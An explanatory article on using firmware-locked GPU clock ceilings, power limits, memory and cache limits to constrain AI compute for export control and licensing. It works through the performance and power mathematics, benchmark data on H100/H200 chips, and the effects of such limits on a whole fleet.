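# Locking GPU clock speeds and power limits in firmware to constrain AI compute

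## What sets a GPU's speed and power draw

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many arithmetic operations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but neural networks need the same kind of parallel arithmetic, and AI companies now train and run large models on thousands of data-centre GPUs. A GPU's speed depends on its design, which is fixed at manufacture, and on its clock speed, which can change many times a second.

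A GPU's maker can cap its clock speed or power draw and store the cap in firmware, the software that the maker loads onto the GPU board or into the chip's own controllers. If the owner cannot alter the firmware, the cap still applies wherever the chip is shipped. Chip makers have restricted the speeds of their products for commercial reasons since at least the 1990s. The same technique could limit how much AI computing a buyer gets from a chip, which makes it relevant to export controls and licensing.

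### From clock frequency to peak rate

A clock signal is a regular electrical pulse, and the chip's circuits advance by one step at each pulse. Clock frequency is the number of these cycles per second: a megahertz (MHz) is a million, a gigahertz (GHz) a billion. A faster clock leaves the work done in each cycle unchanged and makes the cycles come sooner. The highest rate at which a chip can do arithmetic is therefore a plain product:

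peak operations per second = processor blocks × matrix units per block × operations per unit per cycle × clock frequency

NVIDIA (2020) published all four factors for its A100, a data-centre GPU that makes a convenient example. The A100 has 108 processor blocks, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. Each contains 4 matrix units ("tensor cores"), circuits that multiply small grids of numbers, and each matrix unit completes 256 multiply-adds per cycle on 16-bit numbers. A multiply-add counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The clock runs at up to 1.41 GHz, so:

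108 × 4 × 256 × 2 × 1.41 billion ≈ 312 trillion operations per second

That matches the figure NVIDIA advertises. The clock is the only factor here that can change while the chip runs, and the peak rate is proportional to it. At 1,000 MHz, the same A100 would peak at about 221 trillion operations per second, and at 705 MHz, half its top clock, it would peak at 156 trillion.

A frequency means little, though, until one names the chip. The A100's predecessor, the V100, had the higher clock and well under half the peak rate:

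| | Processor blocks | Matrix units per block | Multiply-adds per unit per cycle | Top clock | Peak rate, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | 8 | 64 | 1,530 MHz | 125 trillion/s |
| A100 | 108 | 4 | 256 | 1,410 MHz | 312 trillion/s |

The number format matters too. At an unchanged clock, the A100's peak is 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers and 19.5 trillion on the 64-bit numbers that scientific programs use. It doubles again, for the shorter formats, on neural networks whose zeros fall in a pattern that the matrix units can skip. (The US export-control measure, total processing performance, adjusts for format by multiplying the rate by the bit length.)

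Peak rates also overstate real speed, because NVIDIA calculates them at the boost clock, the highest frequency the chip reaches when conditions allow. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* warned that the A100 might not hold that clock under heavy work. Speed also depends on how fast data reach the processor. The A100's memory runs on its own 1,215 MHz clock and delivers 1,555 gigabytes per second. Slowing the processor blocks does not slow the memory, so a program that spends its time waiting for data loses less speed than the formula suggests.

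### Why speed costs power

The standard approximation for a chip's power draw is:

P ≈ αCV²f + leakage

P is power in watts, f is the clock frequency, and V is the supply voltage. C is capacitance, the electric charge the circuits take up per volt each time they switch. α, the activity factor, is the share of the circuits that switch in a typical cycle, and it depends on the program. A dense matrix multiplication keeps far more of the chip busy than a program that waits on memory. The first term is dynamic power, the power used by switching. Leakage is current that flows through the transistors whether or not they switch.

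*Optimizing performance per watt on GPUs in High Performance Computing* (2014) derives the dynamic term by summing CV²f over all the logic components on the chip. It also models leakage as rising steeply with temperature, in proportion to T²e^(−b/T), where b is a positive constant, so a hot GPU draws more power than a cool one for the same work.

Above a certain point, dynamic power rises faster than clock speed because it depends on the square of the voltage, and a higher clock needs a higher voltage. Shorter cycles give transistors less time to switch, and higher voltage makes them switch faster. *Run-Time Power Modelling in Embedded GPUs with Dynamic Voltage and Frequency Scaling* (2020) gives figures for a small GPU that ran at 380 MHz on 0.82 volts and at 998 MHz on 1.07 volts. If α × C is constant, as in that study, the faster point has 2.6 times the clock speed and about 4.5 times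 the dynamic power, so each cycle uses 1.7 times the energy. Limiting this chip to the slower point would cut its clock speed by 62% and its dynamic power by 78%.

The textbook formula is a good guide to whether power will rise or fall, but real GPUs depart from it, so finding the actual wattage requires measuring the chip. *A Data-Driven Frequency Scaling Approach for Deadline-aware Energy Efficient Scheduling* (2020) points out that a range of frequencies can share one voltage, and within that range dynamic power falls only in proportion to the clock. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026) fitted power curves to five molecular-dynamics workloads on the H100, the A100's successor. Power rose linearly with frequency up to a transition point, then more steeply and nonlinearly above it, which the study attributes to leakage, a minimum supply voltage and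 power-management algorithms in the hardware. Below the transition, running faster even reduced the energy used per unit of work, because the job finished sooner and the chip drew its fixed baseline power for less time.

Two programs can draw quite different amounts of power at the same clock speed. *DEFT* (2026), a system for placing tasks on several GPUs, predicts power from three components: leakage, an idle component that depends on the clock, and a dynamic component that depends on how busy each functional unit is. Programs under the same power limit can therefore run at quite different clock speeds.

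### The control loop

While a GPU is working, a controller repeatedly compares its power and temperature with their limits and adjusts its clock frequency. When there is room under every limit, the controller raises the frequency in steps, along with the voltage each step needs, which is called boosting. It stops when power or temperature reaches its limit, or when the next step would need more voltage than the maker allows. If power or temperature exceeds its limit, the controller lowers the frequency, which is called throttling.

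NVIDIA's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, shows owners what is holding a GPU's clock down. Software may be lowering the clock because the GPU is drawing too much power or is too hot. In more serious cases, the hardware cuts the core clock by a factor of two or more. An outside signal, such as one from the server's power supply, can have the same effect. A GPU can also be slow because it belongs to a synchronised group, whose members are all limited to the speed of the slowest. NVIDIA's *nvmlClocksEventReasons*, the corresponding list for programmers, also includes a "board limit".

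Several limits can apply to a GPU at once, and the lowest one takes effect. For a module that packages a GPU with a companion processor, NVIDIA defines the enforced power limit as the lowest of several limits, only one of which comes from the user's software. A manufacturer that wants to restrict a GPU therefore needs little new machinery, because it can add one more limit to those the control loop already checks. Preventing other people from changing that limit is harder. Low speed alone doesn't show that a GPU has been restricted, since one running at 1,000 MHz may be capped at that speed or may just be hot.

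### Settings, ceilings and locks

Who can change a clock or power setting depends on where it is stored. The driver is the operating system software that applications use to access the GPU, and the computer's owner can replace it. Firmware runs beneath the driver, and the nvidia-smi tool lists separate versions for the driver, the GPU board's BIOS (its start-up firmware) and the firmware of a controller called the GSP. A fuse is a one-time switch in the silicon that permanently records a value or disables a part. A signature is a code the maker computes from a firmware file with a secret key. A chip that checks signatures at start-up will refuse firmware that someone else wrote or altered.

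A *setting* is a value that the owner may change. A *ceiling* is the highest value that the firmware or chip accepts. For example, the power limit in watts that an administrator chooses for an NVIDIA GPU is a setting. It has to lie between a minimum and a maximum that the GPU reports, and that maximum is a ceiling.

From here on, *lock* means a ceiling that the owner is not able or authorised to raise. NVIDIA uses the word differently. The "lock GPU clocks" option in its tool is a setting that holds the clock at or near a frequency the administrator picks, and a companion option releases it. An option available only on NVIDIA's Rubin generation and later is closer to a ceiling. It shifts the GPU's frequency curve by a number of megahertz and accepts only negative numbers, so the administrator can use it to slow the chip but not to speed it up.

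Whether someone is able to remove a limit depends on engineering, which is separate from whether contract and law authorise them to remove it. A limit can be locked in one sense but not the other. For example, a ceiling that any competent administrator could remove, but only by breaking a licence, is locked legally but not technically.

### Why makers lock speeds

Manufacturers limit chips' clock speeds partly for reliability. Chips of the same design differ slightly, and Intel's patent *Overclock detection* describes how manufacturers test processors to find the highest clock speed at which they run without errors, then often rate them lower for safety. Running a chip above its rating (overclocking) uses up that margin. Intel warns customers that altering clock speeds or voltages can shorten a processor's life and affect data integrity.

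Makers also want to sell one design at several prices. According to David Farquhar, a computer-security professional who writes about old hardware, Intel launched the second version of its Pentium in 1994 at 90 and 100 MHz. Many of the chips that failed at those speeds ran reliably at 75 MHz, so Intel sold them at a discount. When production improved, Intel no longer had enough failed chips to meet demand for cheap ones, so it marked some of the good ones as 75 MHz parts. Tom's Hardware's *Important News for Overclockers* described the same practice with the later Pentium II and concluded that there was no reason to buy the 300 MHz version when the 266 MHz one was just as good.

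Dishonest dealers could also profit from overclocking by printing a higher speed on a cheap chip. x86.fr's *The Odd Story of Factory-Downgraded 486s* places the worst of this trade between 1993 and 1998. c't's *Software Exposes Forged Pentium II* (1998) reported 266 MHz processors on the German market with 300 MHz labels or counterfeit casings, a forgery worth about $160 per chip.

Intel responded with the multiplier lock. A processor of that period multiplied the clock of the motherboard's bus, the shared connection between components, so a 66 MHz bus and a multiplier of 4 gave a 266 MHz processor. In 1998, by Farquhar's account, Intel began to fix the multiplier in the Pentium II so owners could no longer change it. AnandTech held that Intel was targeting relabellers and cared little about hobbyists, while Tom's Hardware thought Intel wanted full price for full performance. *Intel Patent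 Aims to Stop Overclocking*, a news report on a separate 2003 patent, quotes Intel's wish to deter "resellers, distributors and/or end users", which is consistent with both views.

AnandTech wrote that nobody had publicly broken the multiplier lock. But the chip's speed was the multiplier times the bus speed, so owners raised the bus speed instead. Farquhar recalls early Celerons, a cheaper Intel line, that were rated at 266 and 300 MHz but ran at 400 and 450 MHz on a faster bus. A GPU lock should therefore limit the resulting frequency, whatever combination of inputs produces it. Intel's *Overclock detection* applies this principle with a circuit that counts the cycles of the operating clock during fixed periods of a reference clock and responds when the count is too high several periods in a row.

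### What a lock could do in AI governance

The simplest use of a locked limit is to keep a chip below a set performance level when it is sold. A government sets the maximum for some class of buyer, and the maker ships a chip capped below it. Nobody needs to change the cap afterwards, so the maker can make it permanent. This is close to what Intel did with its product tiers, except that the buyer may be a company or a state with much more to gain than $160.

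A second job is to let an outsider, such as a regulator or the other party to an agreement, confirm the chip's speed. This also has a small precedent in a program that c't gave its readers to detect overclocked Pentium IIs. Those readers owned the computers they tested and wanted accurate results, whereas an AI company under inspection controls the machine that produces the result and may want to falsify it. The inspector therefore needs evidence that the company cannot forge, such as attestation, a report signed by the chip itself.

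The third is to let an authority change the speed later, for example by slowing a chip when its licence runs out and restoring full speed on renewal. A permanent limit would prevent this, so the limit has to be stored where an authorised party can rewrite it. The owner may then try to use any method the authority has for raising it.

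## Choosing between a clock ceiling, a power limit and other limits

The main ways to slow a GPU are to lock its core clock (the clock of the processor blocks), its memory clock or the power draw of the whole board. A maker could also restrict the caches (small, fast memories between the processor blocks and the main memory) or disable some processor blocks. Each of these limits slows some AI work a great deal and other work hardly at all.

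### Compute-bound and memory-bound work

A program is compute-bound if the speed of arithmetic limits it, and memory-bound if it spends its time waiting for data. Which applies depends on how many operations the program performs for each byte it reads. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) calculate the dividing line for NVIDIA's H200, which can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 4.8 trillion bytes per second, as about 206 operations per byte. Programs below that figure are memory-bound.

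Each time a language model answers a request, its work shifts from compute-bound to memory-bound. It first reads the prompt, a phase called prefill. The GPU processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) together, so it can fetch each of the model's weights once and use it for every token, which makes prefill compute-bound. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, a phase called decode, and the GPU has to read the weights again for each new token. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiply-add, which counts as two operations, so decoding a single request needs only about one operation per byte read.

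A model with 4 billion 16-bit weights fills 8 gigabytes, which an H200 can read at most 600 times a second. A single user therefore can't get more than about 600 tokens per second by this method, however fast the core clock runs. Operators increase the chip's total output by batching, or serving many requests together, so that each weight is used in more operations per read. A batch of 32 raises the ratio to roughly 32 operations per byte, which is still well below 206.

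Training resembles the prompt phase because the GPU processes large batches of complete texts. Training tends to be compute-bound, although GPUs that train a model together also spend time exchanging data and waiting for one another.

Halving the H200's core clock halves the number of operations it can perform per second but doesn't slow its memory reads, so the dividing line falls from 206 operations per byte to about 103. Work above 206 takes twice as long, work below 103 keeps its speed, and work in between slows by a smaller amount. A core-clock ceiling therefore caps the rate of arithmetic but may not slow a particular job.

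### An idealised 700 W chip

A power limit is harder to translate into speed, because the answer depends on how power rises with the clock. Suppose a chip draws 700 W at its top clock, of which 100 W is leakage and 600 W is dynamic power. *GreenLLM* (2025) gives the usual shortcut for the dynamic part: because voltage rises roughly in line with frequency, dynamic power rises with about the cube of the clock. For this chip:

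P = 100 + 600 × (f / f_max)³

Solving for the clock gives:

f / f_max = ((P − 100) / 600)^(1/3)

A 500 W limit leaves 400 W for dynamic power, two-thirds of the original 600 W. The cube root of two-thirds is 0.87, so the chip keeps 87% of its clock speed. A 350 W limit leaves 250 W, and the chip keeps 75%. The 350 W limit therefore halves the chip's total power but reduces its speed by only a quarter, and each operation takes a third less energy. Anyone who halves the power expecting to halve the computing will get a much weaker limit than they wanted.

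The example rests on several assumptions. The program has to draw the full 700 W when nothing restrains it, and its speed has to be proportional to the core clock. All the dynamic power has to follow that clock, the voltage has to keep falling as the clock falls, and leakage has to stay at 100 W throughout. The starting figures are realistic for an H100, since *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts its rated power at 700 W and its idle power at about 100 W. (Idle power includes more than leakage, so the match is a loose one.)

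### What power limits do to real chips

*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) reports the speed of Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, on H100 and H200 GPUs at six power limits. The two GPUs have the same peak arithmetic rate, but the H200's memory is about twice as fast as that of the H100 version tested. The table gives inference speed as a share of the speed at 700 W, next to the share the idealised chip would keep.

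| Power limit | Idealised chip | H100, inference | H200, inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 W | 94% | 98% | 95% |
| 500 W | 87% | 93% | 85% |
| 400 W | 79% | 84% | 75% |
| 300 W | 69% | 67% | 52% |
| 200 W | 55% | 36% | 24% |

The cube rule predicts the H100's speed well down to 300 W. Interpolating between the 300 W and 400 W rows gives about 75% of full speed for the H100 at 350 W, which matches the example's prediction, and about 63% for the H200. At 200 W the rule fails on both chips. Pre-training, the main stage of training a language model, shows a similar pattern. At 400 W the H100 kept 82% of its pre-training speed and the H200 kept 65%. At 200 W they kept 32% and 26%.

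Much of the difference comes from memory. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, ran two simple test programs 50 times on each of 16 GPUs at every limit from 200 W to 700 W. One program multiplied large 64-bit matrices and was compute-bound. The other moved large arrays through memory and did little arithmetic. The memory clocks stayed fixed at 1,593 MHz on the H100 and 3,201 MHz on the H200. Memory drew up to about 120 W on the H100 and 220 W on the H200, so a tight limit left much less power for arithmetic on the H200. The minimum supply voltage also matters, because once the voltage can fall no further, each watt the controller saves lowers the clock speed by more than the cube rule predicts.

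The same fixed demand from memory can even keep a chip's power draw above its limit. With its limit at 200 W, the H200 drew about 250 W on the memory program, although the controller had lowered the core clock to 345 MHz, the slowest the chip supports. *AI Application Benchmarking* found a similar failure on AMD's MI300X, which didn't reliably stay within limits below 400 W. A maker who promises a low wattage should therefore test it with memory-heavy programs as well as with matrix multiplication.

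The idealised chip's most efficient power setting is also too low. Its energy per operation is lowest at about 150 W, where the clock is 44% of maximum. The real H100 was most efficient at 300 to 400 W, depending on the workload, and the H200 mostly at 400 W. An owner who cares about electricity costs may choose a limit in that range anyway, so a lock at 400 W would restrict them little.

Another weakness of power limits is that they cap watts but not operations per watt. Ujeniya and colleagues saw power draw differ by up to 100 W depending on whether they filled the arrays with random or constant numbers, because random data makes more transistors switch. Under a fixed power limit, a GPU can run at a higher clock when its data causes less switching or when better cooling reduces leakage.

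### Producing tokens under a limit

Power limits are least effective during token production, the phase that takes up most of the time in serving language models. Ma and colleagues tested models of about 4 billion weights on an H200 with power limits from 280 W to 700 W. For single requests, and for batches with short answers, the GPU drew only 147 to 292 W, so even the lowest limit barely restricted it. Speed varied by less than 3% across the range. Under the cube rule, speed would have fallen by about a third at 280 W. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) likewise found that a 400 W limit on an H100 didn't slow token production.

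The exception was a large batch with long answers. As an answer grows, the GPU has to read more stored data about the preceding text at each step, and the power draw in some of these tests approached 700 W. In these tests, the 280 W limit cut speed by up to 44%. The same limit on the same chip could thus have no effect on speed or cut it by nearly half, depending on how the operator grouped the requests.

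A power limit can slow a chip abruptly once it takes effect. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a 27-billion-weight model across two RTX PRO 6000 cards from Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after the H100 and H200. On mathematics problems, sent one request at a time, the cards produced about 48 tokens per second at limits of 600, 500 and 400 W. Each card naturally drew about 420 W, so the two higher limits had no effect. At 300 W, the controller cut the clock and speed fell by a factor of 3.1. Energy per token rose to 2.5 times its value at 400 W, because the rest of the server kept drawing power while the job took longer. When the same cards served four requests per second, however, 300 W was the most energy-efficient limit tested. A regulator who wanted a moderate slowdown on this hardware would have trouble finding one wattage that produced it in both uses.

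The effects of a clock ceiling are easier to predict, but it still does little to constrain memory-bound work. Ma and colleagues held the core clock at 780 MHz, 39% of the top setting, and most configurations lost about 1% of their speed or less when answers were about 1,000 tokens long. The GPU used 21–32% less energy. A ceiling that removes three-fifths of peak arithmetic throughput can therefore barely slow an inference business and save it money.

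Part of this tolerance came from the software. In the mode that Ma and colleagues used, at the default clock, the GPU sat idle more than half the time while the host computer prepared the next task. At a lower clock, each task took longer and filled some of the idle time. With software that removes these gaps, the GPU would draw more power and be more sensitive to its clock, so the measured losses might not apply to a large commercial service.

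### Training under a clock ceiling

Ujeniya and colleagues found that the speed of pure matrix multiplication was directly proportional to the core clock. The speed of real training jobs can be far from proportional to it.

In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), all at NVIDIA, lowered GPU clocks during reinforcement learning. In this form of training, the model repeatedly generates answers, a program scores them, and the GPUs update the weights. The researchers could set separate clocks for generating and updating. Their GPUs normally peaked at 1,980 MHz (H100) and 2,062 MHz (GB200, a Blackwell product).

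| GPUs and arrangement | Clock, generating / updating | Energy saved | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s, taking turns at both jobs | 1,800 / 1,500 MHz | 8.3% | −1.0% |
| 16 GB200s, taking turns at both jobs | 1,875 / 1,020 MHz | 11.5% | −0.7% |
| 8 H100s generating, 32 updating, in turn | 1,500 / 1,200 MHz | 28.2% | −0.4% |
| 8 H100s generating, 24 updating, at once | 1,830 / 810 MHz | 19.9% | −0.8% |

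In the last row, 24 of the 32 GPUs ran at 41% of their normal peak clock and the job slowed by less than 1%. GPUs in a separate updating group often wait for answers, so they can work more slowly without delaying the whole job. Sharma and colleagues were looking for settings with small losses, so these rows aren't evidence of a ceiling's typical effect. In most of them the generating GPUs also kept a fairly high clock, which a ceiling on every chip would prevent. Even so, a prediction that assumes training speed is proportional to clock speed could be badly wrong for this kind of training.

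A clock ceiling can affect programs that draw too little power for a power limit to matter. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* compared the two controls on molecular simulations and on a stress test designed to draw as much power as possible. On the H100 and H200, many of the simulations stayed below the power limit even at default settings, including 5 of the 11 benchmarks from one popular package. Lowering the limit often had no effect on them, whereas lowering the clock reduced power in every case. The stress test's power draw fell with the limit throughout the range tested.

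A ceiling also has to be lower than the clock speeds the GPU actually reaches. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the H200 usually ran at about 1,830 MHz when the researchers requested 1,980. When it read prompts under a 600 W limit, its matrix multiplications ran at only 1,500 to 1,600 MHz. A 1,600 MHz ceiling on that machine would remove about a fifth of the nominal top clock and barely slow the prompt phase. *On the Challenges of Energy-Efficiency Analysis in HPC Systems* (2025) warns that modern processors treat frequency settings as "mere suggestions" and recommends reporting the measured frequency. A specification for a lock should also report it.

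### Differences between chips of the same model

Two GPUs with the same part number can run at different speeds under the same power limit. According to *GEM* (2026), manufacturing differences affect both leakage and the clock a chip can reach. A chip that leaks more has less power left for arithmetic, so its controller sets a lower clock. In tests by Ujeniya and colleagues, one H200 drew about 10% more memory power than the others at every limit.

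*GEM* measured the time that GPUs in one server took to produce each token, and the gap between the fastest and slowest grew with the batch size, because larger batches pushed the chips closer to their thermal limits. Speed also varies over time on a single chip. On hardware from production clusters, *PRISM* (2025) reports variation of 0.98% to 6.46% when one GPU ran the same small test 1,000 times. *PACER* (2026) finds that language models increase this variation, because their demands change within microseconds and the power controller works at longer intervals.

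A clock ceiling can remove much of this spread if it is low enough for the weakest chip to sustain. Every chip then runs at the ceiling, and the controller seldom has to intervene. A power limit instead turns differences in leakage into differences in speed. Those differences matter to a regulator who tests a few samples and wants the result to hold for the rest. They also matter to the owner, because a job synchronized across many GPUs runs only as fast as the slowest one.

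### Limiting memory and caches

Limiting memory speed could also slow token production, which depends on memory, but in one rough comparison, halving memory bandwidth slowed well-batched language workloads by much less than half. The H100 in *AI Application Benchmarking* had half the H200's memory bandwidth and the same peak arithmetic speed. At 700 W, it was 11% slower than the H200 at pre-training Llama 3 8B, 9% slower at inference and 31% slower at training an image classifier. Bandwidth wasn't the only difference, because the H200 also had more memory, which permits larger batches, and its faster memory used more of the power allowance.

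A power limit is a poor tool for restricting memory speed. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) notes that a power cap does not distinguish between the core clock and the memory clock. In tests by Ujeniya and colleagues on NVIDIA chips, a power cap lowered the core clock but did not change the memory clock.

The most systematic comparison of memory-side limits is in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), from Princeton University. Ma and Forzani simulated an A100 cycle by cycle as it ran two matrix multiplications, one typical of reading prompts and one typical of producing tokens. In each test, they cut one resource to an eighth of its normal level or multiplied one delay by eight. The interconnect in the table carries data between the processor blocks and the L2 cache, a large cache that all the blocks share. Shared memory is a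 smaller store inside each block.

| Resource cut to one eighth | Prompt phase: speed lost | Token phase: speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| Interconnect clock | 87% | 59% |
| L2 cache clock | 70% | 30% |
| Main memory clock | 60% | 68% |
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache response rate | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access rate | 63% | 17% |
| L2 cache delay, times eight | 3% | 80% |

If a program's speed depended entirely on one resource, cutting that resource to one eighth would reduce the speed by 87.5%. Cutting the interconnect clock to one eighth reduced speed in the prompt phase by almost exactly that much, so the speed of reading prompts depends almost entirely on that clock. None of the three clocks had as strong an effect on producing tokens. The simulation didn't vary the core clock, so its results complement the measurements on real GPUs but don't confirm them.

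Ma and Forzani wanted limits that would restrict language models and leave other uses of the GPU largely intact. They kept clock limits only as a coarse option, because lower clocks slow many kinds of work at once. The four limits they preferred were L2 cache size, L2 response rate and shared-memory access rate for the prompt phase, and L2 delay for the token phase. When they applied these limits to six ordinary GPU programs, including scientific and graphics tasks, all but one lost far less speed than the language-model kernels did. The exception was a physics simulation that relies on shared memory. Disabling processor blocks, by contrast, slowed nearly everything.

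Each of the preferred limits would also need only about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells or fewer, a negligible number on a modern GPU. A chip could switch between levels in a single cycle, though the effect of a smaller L2 cache took up to about 80,000 cycles to settle, which is less than 60 microseconds on an A100. Such quick changes would suit a limit that an authority can change later, for instance under a licence. The shared-memory limit grew out of an undergraduate thesis, *The AI Kill Switch* (2026), in which Malek designed and tested a circuit for it.

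But selectivity can weaken a permanent limit. A chip with a small L2 cache would read prompts slowly but produce tokens at 97% of its normal speed. Some operators already assign the two phases to separate groups of GPUs, and they could use the restricted chips for tokens. A limit on L2 delay would do the opposite, slowing token production but having little effect on prompt reading. In simulation, the delay also stopped affecting token production once the batch reached roughly 512 to 1,024, when that work began to behave like prompt work. A maker would have to combine limits to cover both phases, and most pairs that Ma and Forzani tried did less together than their separate effects would suggest. These limits would also require new chips, whereas existing GPUs already have the circuits for changing the core clock.

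### Disabling processor blocks

Disabling half the processor blocks halves the peak rate of arithmetic, just as halving the clock does, but it saves less power. If the idealised 700 W chip runs all its blocks at half the clock, its dynamic power falls to an eighth and the chip draws 175 W. If it runs half its blocks at full clock, its dynamic power only halves and the chip draws 400 W, assuming the disabled blocks still leak. Disabling blocks therefore raises the owner's running cost per operation, while a clock ceiling lowers it.

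The clock limit and the limit on the number of blocks also interact. *Energy-Aware Scheduling for Serverless LLM Serving on Shared GPUs* (2026) found that the clock speed that uses the least energy can change with the number of blocks assigned to a model. For someone specifying a limit, it matters more that peak rate depends on both the clock speed and the number of blocks, so a cap on peak rate has to fix both. If only the number of blocks is locked, an owner who manages to raise the clock speed recovers some of the lost arithmetic rate.

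### Shorter numbers at the same clock

Even with both fixed, the owner can get more operations out of each cycle by using shorter numbers. Multiplying shorter numbers takes much less circuitry, so designers can fit more multipliers into the same area. The H100's peak is 67 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers and 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers, nearly 15 times as many.

Switching to a shorter number format can cancel the effect of a clock ceiling. An A100 capped at half its top clock still reaches 312 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, the same as an uncapped A100 on 16-bit numbers. Shorter weights also speed up token production because they take less time to read. The 4-billion-weight model that fills 8 gigabytes at 16 bits fills 4 gigabytes at 8 bits, so an H200 could read it up to 1,200 times a second instead of 600. The owner's gain depends on how well the model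 tolerates less exact arithmetic. A specification should therefore state the peak rate permitted in each number format, and the maker can then derive the clock ceiling from the format that comes closest to its limit.

### Which limit to use

On existing chips, the best way to cap peak arithmetic is to limit the measured core clock and fix the number of enabled blocks. A power limit can back this up, but wattage alone is too imprecise a measure of speed. Neither limit reliably slows token production, so a maker with that aim has to restrict memory or the caches.

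| Limit | What it bounds | What it lets through | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core-clock ceiling | Peak arithmetic in each number format | Most token production; training jobs that spend time waiting; gains from shorter numbers | To cap peak arithmetic uniformly across existing chips |
| Power limit | Board wattage, if the chip can obey it | Anything that draws less than the limit; more efficient programs; better-cooled or less leaky chips | To control electricity and heat, or as a second limit behind a clock ceiling |
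| Memory-clock ceiling | Rate of reading main memory | Compute-bound work, including much training and prompt reading | To slow token production, especially in small batches |
| Cache and shared-memory limits | Movement of data inside the chip | The phase that the particular limit doesn't affect; many non-AI programs | In new chips that should stay useful for other work |
| Disabled processor blocks | Peak arithmetic at a given clock | Much memory-bound work; any gain from a higher clock | For a permanent product tier, together with a clock ceiling |

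## Working out what a per-chip limit does to a whole fleet

A per-chip limit caps the speed of one chip, but a regulator usually cares about how much computing the owner can do in total. That total also depends on how many chips the owner has, how busy they are and how long they run.

### Total compute

The number of operations that a fleet completes is:

total compute = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × time

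Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve in practice. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the total operations that go into a model, a rough guide to its capabilities, from operations per second, a measure of hardware capacity. A clock ceiling lowers only operations per second, and the owner can restore the total by changing the other factors, such as utilisation.

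DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published enough about its V3 language model to fill in the formula. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main stage of training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 54 days. (The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA altered to comply with US export rules.) The model read 14.8 trillion tokens. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put the work at about 250 billion operations per token, which makes 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations in all. If the H800 has the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, utilisation was about 39%:

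2,048 × 989 trillion × 0.39 × 4.68 million seconds ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high, so utilisation measured against that peak was about 20%.

If each chip's speed is cut by 20%, the owner needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many chips, or 1.25 times as long, to do the same work. With that cut, DeepSeek would have needed 2,560 chips or 68 days. In general, a cut of c multiplies the number of chips or the time by 1/(1 − c). Halving the speed doubles the number of chips needed, and a 90% cut multiplies it by ten.

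The same formula can size a limit. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose an authority wants to stop the owner of 10,000 chips from reaching that total within 180 days. At 40% utilisation, the ceiling has to be:

10²⁵ / (10,000 × 0.4 × 15.6 million seconds) ≈ 161 trillion operations per second

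That is about a sixth of an H100's peak, a far deeper cut than 20%. If the buyer has 20,000 chips, the ceiling has to be half that, about 80 trillion. Deriving a ceiling from a target for total compute therefore requires knowing, or limiting, how many chips the buyer will hold.

Utilisation is the least certain input. Slower chips spend less of their time waiting for data and for one another, so a clock ceiling tends to raise utilisation and reduce the fleet's output by a smaller percentage than it reduces clock speed. Adding chips tends to lower utilisation because they have more data to exchange. An authority should assume high utilisation when it sets a limit, since the owner has a strong incentive to improve it.

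### Chips sold before the lock existed

A lock in new chips doesn't affect those already in use. The fraction of compute the whole fleet loses is the locked chips' share of its compute multiplied by the cut to each locked chip. If a 30% cut applies to chips that supply 40% of a fleet's compute, the fleet loses 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of its total. The share is measured by compute rather than by number of chips because a few new chips can supply more compute than many old ones.

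The 12% assumes that the owner keeps locked and unlocked chips in separate jobs. A synchronised job that mixes the two and divides its work equally would run at the locked chips' speed and lose the full 30%, so a sensible owner avoids this. The owner may also use the locked chips to generate tokens, which a clock ceiling barely slows, reducing the loss to below 12%.

Unlocked chips could remain in use for years. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms such as operation counters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. A firmware ceiling on an existing design should take less time to develop, but owners would not replace their old chips any faster.

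Old chips matter less in a fleet that is growing quickly. If a fleet's compute would otherwise double each year and every new chip is subject to the 30% cut, the cut removes 15% of the total after one year and 22.5% after two.

### When electricity is the scarce input

Total compute can rise under a per-chip power limit. Suppose a site has a fixed supply of electricity and its owner can get as many chips as it wants. Lowering each chip from 700 W to 350 W lets the site run twice as many. The idealised 700 W chip keeps about 75% of its speed at 350 W, so the site's total compute rises to about 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 times its original level.

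If a site adds chips to use up the electricity saved by a per-chip limit, its total output rises whenever each chip's speed falls by a smaller proportion than its power. A very low limit reverses the effect. At 200 W, 29% of its original limit, the H200 kept 24% of its inference speed, so a site full of such chips would lose about 16% of its output even after adding chips.

A real data centre would gain less than 50%, because that figure counts only the power that the GPUs use. Each GPU also needs a share of the server's processors, fans and network equipment. If that share uses 300 W, halving the GPU's power reduces the total per GPU from 1,000 W to 650 W. The site can then power 1.54 times as many GPUs, and total compute rises by 15%.

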